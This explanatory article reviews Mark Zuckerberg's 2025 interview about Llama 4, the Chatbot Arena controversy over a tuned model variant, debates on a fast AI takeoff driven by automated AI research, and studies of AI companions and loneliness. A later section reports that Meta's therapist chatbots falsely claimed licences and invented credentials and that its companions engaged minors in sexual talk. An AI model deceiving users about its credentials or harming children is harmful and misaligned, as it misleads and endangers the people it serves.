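# Mark Zuckerberg's April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: Llama 4, AI friends and doubts about a fast takeoff

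## What was the interview, and how good was Llama 4?

On 29 April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Mark Zuckerberg*, a 75-minute interview with the founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Patel's show features long conversations, many with people who build AI systems. Zuckerberg had appeared on it in April 2024, when Meta had just launched Llama 3, the third generation of its language models. This time the subject was Llama 4, which Meta had released on 5 April. The episode came out on the day of LlamaCon, Meta's conference for developers who use the Llama models.

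The conversation began with Llama 4 and its rivals, then moved to the intelligence explosion (the idea that once AI can do AI research, each better system would speed up work on the next). After that it covered AI friends and therapists, the Chinese company DeepSeek, open models and ways of making money from AI. The last twenty minutes were about Zuckerberg's job, the technology companies' relations with Donald Trump, and productivity.

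Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that outperforms them at nearly all intellectual work. Zuckerberg used the terms almost interchangeably ("general intelligence, superintelligence, whatever you call it"). He told Patel that all the leading labs, including Meta, were trying to build it, but he had doubts about how fast it would come.

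### The models and the case for speed

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Meta lets anyone download Llama's parameters and run the models on their own machines, under a licence with some conditions. Such models are usually called open-weight, though Zuckerberg calls them open source.

The launch post, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives sizes for three models. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion to process each token (a word or part of a word). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and Maverick sends each token to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others. The computer has to hold all 400 billion parameters in memory, but it does only as much arithmetic as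 a far smaller model would, so answers come faster and cost less. Scout fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip once compressed, and Maverick fits on a single server of H100s.

The third model, Behemoth, was still in training. According to the post, it had "nearly two trillion" parameters, 288 billion of them active at a time; Zuckerberg told Patel it had more than 2 trillion and would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". He did not expect anyone to run it in a consumer product. It was meant for distillation, which is training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Meta had already trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs. Zuckerberg estimated, without citing a test, that distillation could keep 90 or 95% of a big model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size.

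He promised two more models. "Little Llama" would follow the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the most popular of that generation, and would arrive within a few months. A reasoning model would come out "at some point". Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and code but takes more time and computing power.

Patel said that the gap between the best closed and open models seemed to have widened, and that OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were beating Maverick on several major tests. Zuckerberg replied that the labs were specialising. He said that someone who wants the best model for mathematics should use a reasoning model, but people chatting with an assistant on their phone won't wait half a minute and are better served by a generally good answer in half a second. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, had almost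 a billion monthly users, most of them on WhatsApp, so the cost of each answer mattered a great deal. Meta had sized Scout and Maverick to fit on one server and reply quickly enough for spoken conversation.

This is a sound reason for building Maverick the way Meta did, but a weaker reply to Patel, because the rivals he had named were small, cheap models that he placed in the same class as Maverick. The point about waiting does have some force against o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. Zuckerberg preferred to judge models by "user value in Meta AI", and Patel objected that nobody could compare other companies' models that way. Zuckerberg thought Meta might be able to, by running other models in its product. Outsiders would still have to take Meta's word for the results, and people use Meta AI partly because it is already in WhatsApp.

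### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Patel had also mentioned that Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, or LM Arena, at the time the most influential public ranking of language models. A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also used to rank sports players. The method assumes each model has a fixed strength and calculates the odds from the difference between two models' strengths. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. A lead of 100 points means about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 means about 51%. The published scores are the strengths that best fit all the votes. Not every pair of models has to be compared, but the votes must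 be a fair sample of how each model performs.

At launch, Maverick had appeared to rank far higher than 35th. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which took second place, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could download, which was a different model, did not seem that good. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the Arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. They also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described its answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the operators added the downloadable Maverick, it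 ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That put it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

Zuckerberg told Patel that many benchmarks are "quite easily gameable". He said Meta had gone astray by chasing them too hard, and that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, "a great model", was nowhere near the top of the Arena. He added that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick to be "way at the top", but that the version Meta released had no such tuning and so ranked lower. The two Maverick rankings support his claim that the gaming was easy. He didn't mention that Meta had cited the tuned version's score in its own launch post as evidence of Maverick's value for money.

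At the end of the same month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the Arena's rules favoured this sort of thing. A company could test many variants under false names and publish only the score of the one it liked. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They drew on records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing in secret, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025, along with the anonymous models' replies about their identity. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43.

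Part of their objection is statistical. An Arena score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. If a company tests several variants and reports only the highest score, that score will on average be too high, even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the effect for larger numbers of variants, but the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It gives an increase of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The 100-point figure looks like a leftover from an earlier simulation.

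Singh and colleagues also complained that Arena data was shared unevenly. Each contest gives a company a real user's request, which it can train on. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little, as one would expect if the model had learned the test.

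The site's operators, now called Arena, disputed each point. They wrote that the 100-point gain came from bell curves whose width the critics had picked arbitrarily. Their own analysis found that private testing added around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this benefit shrank towards zero as new votes came in. They said the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them showed nothing beyond ordinary noise. They also said that gains on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 items judged by an AI, did not carry over to votes by people. In response to the charge of favouritism, they said that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models that year. But Arena promised to mark retired models openly and, where a company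 had tested more than ten variants in parallel, to label the score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

The operators have the stronger case on luck. Eleven points amounts to fewer than two extra votes in a hundred, and the gain shrinks as more votes come in. But a company's variants usually differ, so it can choose the one Arena voters like best, and more votes don't remove that advantage. Arena regards letting companies do this as a service, since it helps them find their best model. Willison thought it gave them an active incentive to game the ranking, and was disappointed that the operators' initial reply didn't address this.

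Who is right depends on whether voters reward what users need, and on whether the public gets the variant that scored best. With Maverick the public did not get that variant, although the operators had said that they published scores only for models that companies release. The drop from second place to 32nd is also far larger than luck in choosing among variants could produce, so it came from the tuning.

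### What became of Llama 4

Scout and Maverick are the only Llama 4 models that Meta is known to have released. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes from January of that year, still lists Behemoth only as a preview. "Little Llama" and the reasoning model do not appear in Meta's public line-up. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* page for developers offered Llama 4 as the newest Llama, alongside newer models called Muse.

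In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks", as relayed by Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This goes further than the Arena affair, which involved a single leaderboard. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and has long held that language models are a limited technology, so he had no reason to be kind, but his account fits what the Arena's operators had found. He added that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. According to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, he also said that Zuckerberg sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

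None of this showed in the interview, where Zuckerberg called himself "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 releases. That month, however, he was asking outsiders for advice. According to Witman (2026), *A 44-minute call and a memo*, he called Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, one of the sponsors of Patel's episode. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo saying that in Zuckerberg's place he would rely on a small number of very good people and be willing to start again from scratch. In June 2025 Wang moved to Meta in a deal worth $14 billion, according to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, and took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

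In September 2026, Zuckerberg said on the *Sources* podcast that Meta was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on" when it launched Llama 4. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he said he had wrongly assumed that scaling up language models would resemble Meta's other work in machine learning. His remedy was a team small enough for its members to hold the whole project in their heads, with desks around his own. He had given Patel a different explanation in April 2025, attributing Maverick's ranking to faulty benchmarks and a deliberate preference for speed.

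The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and The Next Web reports that Meta kept it closed. Witman reports that Muse Wonder followed on 12 October and is the first of the lab's models that Meta calls frontier-class. A month before that release, according to The Next Web, Zuckerberg would not commit when asked on the *Sources* podcast whether Meta's next large model, code-named Watermelon, would reach the frontier.

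## Why did Zuckerberg doubt a fast takeoff, and was he right?

A fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion in which the loop of AI doing AI research would carry AI from human level to far beyond it in weeks or months. Zuckerberg's view in April 2025 was roughly that the loop was real but would take years.

Patel presented the argument for a fast takeoff that he thought many people in the leading labs believed. Once a lab has fully automated software engineering and AI research, it can run millions of copies of its AI engineers. In weeks or months, they might make as much progress as people made between Llama 1 and Llama 4, which took a little over two years. The first lab to automate this work would also be the first to reach superintelligence.

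The fullest statement of this view at the time was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published that month with Scott Alexander and three others. In it, a fictional American lab automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario allows for practical limits. With 200,000 copies of its automated coder at work, the lab improves its algorithms only about four times as fast as it otherwise would. Progress speeds up much more later, once the systems have become better at research as well as programming.

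Zuckerberg called the idea "pretty compelling" and said it was why Meta had a big coding effort. Meta was building a coding agent and an AI research agent specifically to advance Llama, and did not plan to sell them as general tools. But he doubted that this was "the whole game". Patel then asked why Meta bothered with personal assistants at all when it could reach superintelligence first and deal with everything else later.

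### His reasons for expecting a slower course

Zuckerberg's main objection was that hardware takes time. He used the example of a gigawatt cluster, a set of AI chips that draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Nvidia has to get each new generation of its systems working reliably. Then the buyer has to work out the networking, put up the building, get permits and find the energy. Gas turbines and green power each have their own supply chain. In his engineering experience, solving one bottleneck exposes the next. He also saw experiments as a bottleneck, because testing each new idea takes compute and sometimes people.

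He also thought that people and assistants have to learn from each other. Users find out what an assistant is good for, the assistant learns what they care about, and developers improve it in response. Even a perfect assistant could not refer on its first day to a conversation from two years earlier. He expected the labs to specialise, some in coding or business software and others in entertainment or companionship. He compared this to the internet, which turned out to be for both knowledge work and consumer apps, though people could once have asked which it would be for.

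The points about learning and specialisation are mostly about products. They are good reasons to expect daily life to change gradually, but a lab whose AI is improving its own successor doesn't have to wait for WhatsApp users to adapt. Specialisation is also a poor guide to what happens after one lab has superintelligence, since that lab could move into everyone else's speciality. When Patel suggested that WhatsApp chats might be useless for training an artificial programmer, Zuckerberg agreed that people mostly don't code there, and pointed to the agents that Meta's own engineers use, which have "their own feedback loop". Meta was therefore relying on the same loop as its rivals for AI research, and Zuckerberg's case against a fast takeoff depends on his points about hardware and experiments.

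### The advertising tests

His best evidence was a project from a few years earlier, which he thought had been on Meta's advertising team. The team tried to automate its experiments on ranking, the process that decides which ads a person sees. The system would look through every experiment engineers had run on the ads, identify what had worked, and propose new ones. But the people on the team already had more good ideas than they had compute, or groups of users, to test them with.

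Even a company with 3.5 billion users can run short of people to test on, because improvements to a mature product are small and small effects need large samples. Suppose 1% of users click on an ad and a new ranking method raises that to 1.05%. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of the two groups is 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the click rate and d is the difference to detect. Here it gives about 630,000 per group, or nearly 1.3 million in all, which fits Zuckerberg's figure of "hundreds of thousands or millions". With a million people per test and nobody in two tests at once, Meta has room for 3,500 tests at a time. It can run more by putting the same person in several tests, as long as the changes don't affect one another.

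More ideas therefore help only if they are better than the ones already being tested. Zuckerberg set a very high bar, requiring the AI's average idea to beat everything the team's best people already had in testing. That bar is right if nobody can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them. If the team or the AI can, a few excellent ideas among thousands of poor ones would be enough to displace the weakest tests. He expected AI to clear the bar "pretty quickly" and wondered whether in five or ten years no group of people would be able to match its hypotheses.

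Three months later, Zuckerberg told Lessin (2025) in the interview *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook* that Meta was seeing "glimpses" of models, even ones based on Llama, improving the Facebook algorithm on their own. He didn't say how much they had improved it.

The example applies only partly to AI research. A lab can usually test whether a new training method works without showing anything to a million people, but it does need chips, and the biggest experiments need a great many.

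### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is compute and L is research labour, whether by people or by AI. The weight a sets how much each input counts. The key parameter, r, describes how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable. The further r falls below zero, the more the scarcer input limits output. The table shows output as labour grows, with compute fixed at K = 1 and a = 0.5.

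| Research labour | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

If r is −1, Zuckerberg is right and Patel's millions of engineers only double the pace of research. If r is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour gives about thirty times the output, so two years of progress would take less than a month.

Nobody has a reliable value for r. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic model found that compute and labour can replace each other fairly well, which would put r above zero. They then accounted for the growth of the largest models, which means that a full-scale experiment needs more compute each year. With that change, the same data showed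 that neither compute nor labour is much use without the other. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, but no one knows how often an AI researcher would need the large one.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2025 that software can keep improving on fixed hardware, which would be a way round this limit. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip, including the chips that run the next experiments, so the K in the formula can grow without new data centres. Even at r = −1 with unlimited labour, output is 2K, so doubling what each chip can do doubles the pace of research. On their account, the loop speeds up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. If it yields less than that, improvements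 get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, and progress slows.

Zuckerberg said nothing about this in April 2025, but he has since accepted the possibility. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, he wrote that a self-improving AI could in theory get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". A lab with a fraction of the world's compute might then have more effective intelligence than everyone else combined. He offered the hundredfold figure as a hypothetical and gave no evidence that such a gain is achievable. But if it is, the time it takes to build a data centre isn't a firm limit on takeoff. The essay also weakens his point about specialisation, because he presents a single dominant superintelligence as a real danger, to be prevented by spreading compute and access widely.

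So his April argument shows that a million artificial engineers would not do a million engineers' worth of research, but it doesn't show that a takeoff would be slow.

### The coding forecast

Zuckerberg also guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's Llama research within 12 to 18 months, or between the end of April and the end of October 2026. The episode's title, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, extended this to the whole company, most of whose code has nothing to do with Llama. His standard was demanding, since he meant an agent that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems, and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team". He excluded autocomplete, which finishes code that a person has started.

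Within two months Meta had put a new lab in charge of its main models, now called Muse, so the forecast can no longer be checked exactly as he made it. His later remarks are consistent with the direction of his forecast, but they don't give a percentage. In the August 2026 essay he wrote that Meta's engineers were creating new apps in a fraction of the time it used to take. In an interview on 25 September 2026, he described coding agents as the biggest development of the past year, according to *扎克伯格谈Muse*, a Chinese report by 龙玥 (Long Yue).

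In July, however, Zuckerberg told employees that the development of AI agents "has not accelerated in the way we expected" over the previous four months, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (Wheatley, 2026). He expected more substantial benefits within three to six months. He was talking about agents in general, including those for Meta's customers, so his comments don't refute the coding forecast. But he made them about two months into the period he had named for that forecast, and he evidently wasn't seeing the surge that believers in a fast takeoff would expect from automated coding.

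Even a clear success would be weak evidence of a fast takeoff, because an agent can write nearly all of a lab's code while people still choose the experiments and wait for chips to run them. Zuckerberg made this point about the advertising team.

### How long the gigawatt cluster took

Meta has since built a cluster of the kind he described. By July 2025, he told Lessin, crews were working around the clock on two sites, Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana. He had not wanted to spend four years putting up concrete buildings, so Meta was installing networks and chips in hurricane-proof tents. That month he said Prometheus would come online in 2026 and Hyperion could grow to five gigawatts over several years, according to *Meta is building “several” multi-gigawatt compute clusters, according to Mark Zuckerberg*.

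Prometheus, Meta's Ohio site, was completed on schedule and by late September 2026 had passed one gigawatt and was mostly in use, 龙 reports. The Next Web adds that it was already training the successors to Watermelon, Meta's next large model. In October, *Inside Prometheus*, an article by Meta's engineers (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), credited the company's infrastructure with making the Muse models possible. Meta had a working gigawatt cluster about 17 months after the interview with Patel. That is much faster than four years, and it shows that a determined company can shorten some of the delays Zuckerberg listed. It is still far too slow for new buildings to play any part in a takeoff lasting weeks, which would have to happen on chips already in place.

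The Louisiana cluster was still under construction in September 2026. Zuckerberg says that Meta builds its own generating capacity wherever it invests, to keep local electricity prices low, so it has to finish power plants as well as data centres. It also needs local support. In Richland Parish, where the site is, teachers received a $50,000 bonus in 2026 out of the extra tax revenue, and Meta has promised a fund for every community it builds in. Zuckerberg still complains that building is harder in the United States than in China. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) reports that Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole was passing five gigawatts in October.

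Wheatley reports that in April 2026 Meta raised its forecast of capital spending to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Meta had decided at the end of 2025 to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models. He said he had asked Alexandr Wang, the head of the new lab, "are you sure this is going to work?" Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", Witman reports. Zuckerberg had explained in September 2025 that he would rather risk "misspending a couple of hundred billion" than be late to superintelligence, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*. That can be a sensible policy even for someone who thinks early superintelligence is unlikely, provided that missing it would be much worse than building too soon.

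### Did he change his mind?

Within three months of the interview, Zuckerberg was talking about superintelligence more urgently. In an open letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that the improvement of AI systems was "slow for now, but undeniable" and that superintelligence was "now in sight", as SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports. Earlier that month he had told Lessin that nobody knew whether it would take three, five or seven years, but that Meta should "bet and act as if" it would be ready in two to three. He meant this as a planning assumption, and claimed only that there was "a shot at that". In his August 2026 essay he was less guarded, writing that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years".

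In the interview, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure that AI still needed a fundamental breakthrough in model design. He thought the labs more or less knew what to do, and that a company with a large enough cluster could succeed by brute force. He expected training on several gigawatts to produce something close to AGI or even superintelligence. Better designs would still help a company get ahead, he said, because today's systems may be a million times less efficient than the human brain.

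This fits what he told Patel better than it first appears to. In both interviews he treated the pace of progress as dependent on compute. In April 2025 the big clusters still had to be built, which was a reason to expect delay, but by September 2026 he had one running and a larger one on the way. He had expected superintelligence all along, but he now thought it was nearer. With the August essay he also began to take seriously the idea that a self-improving system could advance faster than the construction schedule.

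His views on timing have also tended to suit Meta's business. In April 2025 Meta had an assistant with almost a billion users but no frontier model, and gradual progress in AI would have favoured the company. By July he was recruiting researchers at great expense, and told Lessin that one of Meta's main attractions was the amount of compute each of them would have. When he published the essay, he told Sources that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models". This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to his July 2026 remark about agents, which he made to his own staff and which did not help Meta.

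## What did he expect of AI friends and daily life with AI, and why did critics object?

Patel said that people already had meaningful relationships with AI companions (chatbots that serve as a friend, partner or therapist) and asked how to keep those relationships healthy. Zuckerberg's answer spread more widely than any other part of the interview.

Zuckerberg said he designs products on the principle that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives, so when they value something that an outsider thinks is bad, most of the time "they're right and you're wrong". He allowed that products sometimes do harm and need careful design, but thought that banning things in advance often destroys value. He said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "something like 15", and that AI could supply some of the missing connection. People were already using Meta AI to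 prepare for hard conversations with a girlfriend or a boss, and he expected this to become more compelling as the assistant got to know them. Asked whether AI would replace meeting in person, his default answer was "probably not", because physical connection is better in many ways for those who can have it. He expected the stigma around AI relationships to fade as society found words for why they are rational.

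He thought existing products were primitive, often just a picture of an AI therapist or girlfriend with some rough animation. Meta was working on lifelike avatars, and he imagined an always-on video chat with an AI that also used gestures.

Zuckerberg didn't say how many AI friends people would have or claim that AI would fill the whole gap between three friends and 15, though some retellings had him proposing 12 AI friends per person. That figure resembles the one in a joke by Paul Fairie, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television*, in which the average American has 3 eggs but wants 15, and a businessman offers 12 photographs of eggs. The joke is unfair to what Zuckerberg said, but it exposes a weak point in his argument, which holds only if a chatbot satisfies the same want that a friend does.

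### Do Americans have fewer than three friends?

Zuckerberg gave no source for his figures. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* looked for one, and the closest it found was a 2024 survey for Talkspace, an online therapy company. The survey covered only men, who had on average five general friends, three close friends and two best friends.

Pixel Envy suggested that the first figure came from a May 2021 poll by the Survey Center on American Life. In that poll of 2,019 adults, 49% had three or fewer close friends, according to The Independent, so about half had four or more. Pew Research Center's *What does friendship look like in America?* reports that, of 5,057 adults surveyed in July 2023, 8% had no close friends, 53% had between one and four, and 38% had five or more. A YouGov poll that Pixel Envy cites fits Zuckerberg's claim better, with over 52% reporting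 one to three.

But he was talking about people they "would consider friends", a wider group than close friends. Pennington, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The American Friendship Project*, asked 2,243 adults in 2023 how many friends they had in total, and 51% said six or more. His figure is therefore much too low for friends in general, though only a little low for close friends.

Pixel Envy traces the figure of 15 friends to the work of Robin Dunbar, a British psychologist, and notes that its accuracy is disputed. Dunbar was also estimating how many close relationships people keep up, not how many they want. In Pennington and colleagues' surveys, over 75% were satisfied with the number of friends they had, but more than 40% wanted to be closer to them. The Survey Center on American Life's *America's "Friendship Recession" Is Weakening Civic Life* (2023) found only about half of the public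 fully satisfied with the number. Still, in Pennington and colleagues' study, the larger of the two, a lack of closeness was the more common complaint, and more friends of any kind won't necessarily fix that.

Zuckerberg would have had a better case if he had focused on isolated people instead of the average American. About 16% of adults feel lonely or isolated all or most of the time, according to a Pew survey that Fortune (2025) cites, and roughly two in ten have no close friends outside their family, up from 3% in 1990. For them, a chatbot should be compared with having nobody to talk to.

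### Do companions make people less lonely?

The best evidence for Zuckerberg's view comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), they found that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. They also ran a seven-day study with a control group. Loneliness fell more among chatbot users who sent more messages, but this result only just reached statistical significance, and participants chose how much to write. The review also cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' well-being compared with students who didn't get the app.

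A larger trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI was less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free). The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that voice seemed to help at low levels of use and that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier. Fang and colleagues withdrew these findings in a revised abstract, saying they had detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The remaining finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less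 sociable with other people.

That could mean heavy use makes people lonely, or that people whose lives are getting lonelier talk to chatbots more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but doesn't settle which explanation is right. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was better or worse than nothing. Participants averaged only slightly more than five minutes a day with a chatbot that wasn't really a companion, and 71.5% had never used a companion app.

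A Canadian trial in 2026 did include a comparison without AI. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

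Zuckerberg could accept that a real student did better, which is unsurprising. It is worse for him that the chatbot did no better than the journal, because his case rests on AI being better than nothing. The review gives two reasons for caution. The students had briefly met their partners face to face before texting, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, an ability Zuckerberg thinks is essential. The result also needn't contradict the relief that De Freitas and colleagues found, since a chat can make someone feel better for the evening without making them less lonely two weeks later.

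He also claimed that AI would probably not replace contact in person. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested a similar claim by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw people in person more often. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the ban ended.

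About 84% of these people used AI chiefly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think the explanation is that people who can't ask ChatGPT ask somebody else, and some participants described asking friends, family and coworkers. So AI may displace some human contact even when people don't treat it as a friend.

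The effect is small, though, and the trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Nearly a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had broken the ban. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier trials also found little change in well-being. One of these, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction, but this doesn't establish that the companionship is the cause.

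On present evidence, Zuckerberg was right that AI companions can comfort people. Nobody has shown that they cure loneliness, and his guess that they wouldn't replace real-life relationships looks somewhat too optimistic.

### How Meta's own companions behaved

Zuckerberg told Patel that "a handful of companies" were making virtual therapists and girlfriends. 404 Media pointed out that Meta was one of them. Meta's AI Studio let users create chatbot characters, many of them therapists. 404 Media had reported that same week, after an investigation, that these therapist bots claimed to have licences and invented credentials. When its reporter asked Meta about the bots, the company replied with a general statement about improving its products.

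On the Saturday before the interview came out, the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation that found Meta's AI companions engaged in sexual talk with minors. According to 404 Media, a Meta spokesperson accused the reporters of forcing "fringe" scenarios, though Meta had closed AI Studio to minors by the time of 404 Media's review.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta rulebook, over 200 pages long, had permitted the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they check companion chatbots for harm to children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. In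 January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

Meta has also faced lawsuits over children's safety. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by August 2026 a New Mexico case had ended with Meta designated a public nuisance, and four other states were seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties. These cases concern the dangers of Meta's platforms for children in general, rather than AI companions in particular.

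Even someone who accepts Zuckerberg's rule about respecting people's choices should object to the therapist bots, because users can't judge a bot's value if it falsely claims to be licensed. The rule is also a poor fit for children, some of whom rely on AI companions. In a survey cited by the 2026 review, 12% of 1,060 teenagers had used companions for emotional or mental health support.

### Do people know what is good for them?

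Patel called himself "pretty libertarian" about this, but he wasn't sure that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spent on it. He had also tried a demonstration of Orion, Meta's prototype augmented reality glasses, in which he sat at breakfast while short videos scrolled past at the edge of his vision. He worried about people getting "totally reward-hacked by our technology". In AI research, reward hacking is when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Patel meant that technology could similarly satisfy people's impulses at the expense of their interests.

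Zuckerberg replied that the demonstration was only meant to show multitasking and holograms. He agreed that nobody would want things competing for their attention in the corner of their eye all day. He said good glasses should "get out of the way", and he thought people would develop norms against digital clutter, much as they dislike a cluttered room. His answer is sensible about glasses, but it assumes people will reject what is bad for them, and Patel's TikTok example was a reason to doubt that.

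The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this criticism much more forcefully. He argued that Zuckerberg treats any choice Meta can persuade people to make as proof that the choice is good for them, however much Meta has distorted the setting in which they make it. In his view, this ignores addiction, short-sightedness and products designed to exploit both, as well as what happens to social life when everyone makes the same choices. Mowshowitz accepted AI friends and therapists in principle and thought Meta could build ones that really helped people, but he expected its incentives and way of thinking to produce something else.

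The best defence of Zuckerberg is that somebody has to judge what is valuable to users, and outsiders often judge badly. A person with no one to talk to at two in the morning may understand what a chatbot is and still be glad of it. Zuckerberg also said only that users are right "most of the time". But he gave no way to identify the exceptions, and he told Patel that the free version of Meta's assistant would surely end up carrying advertising, which gives the company a financial reason to overlook them.

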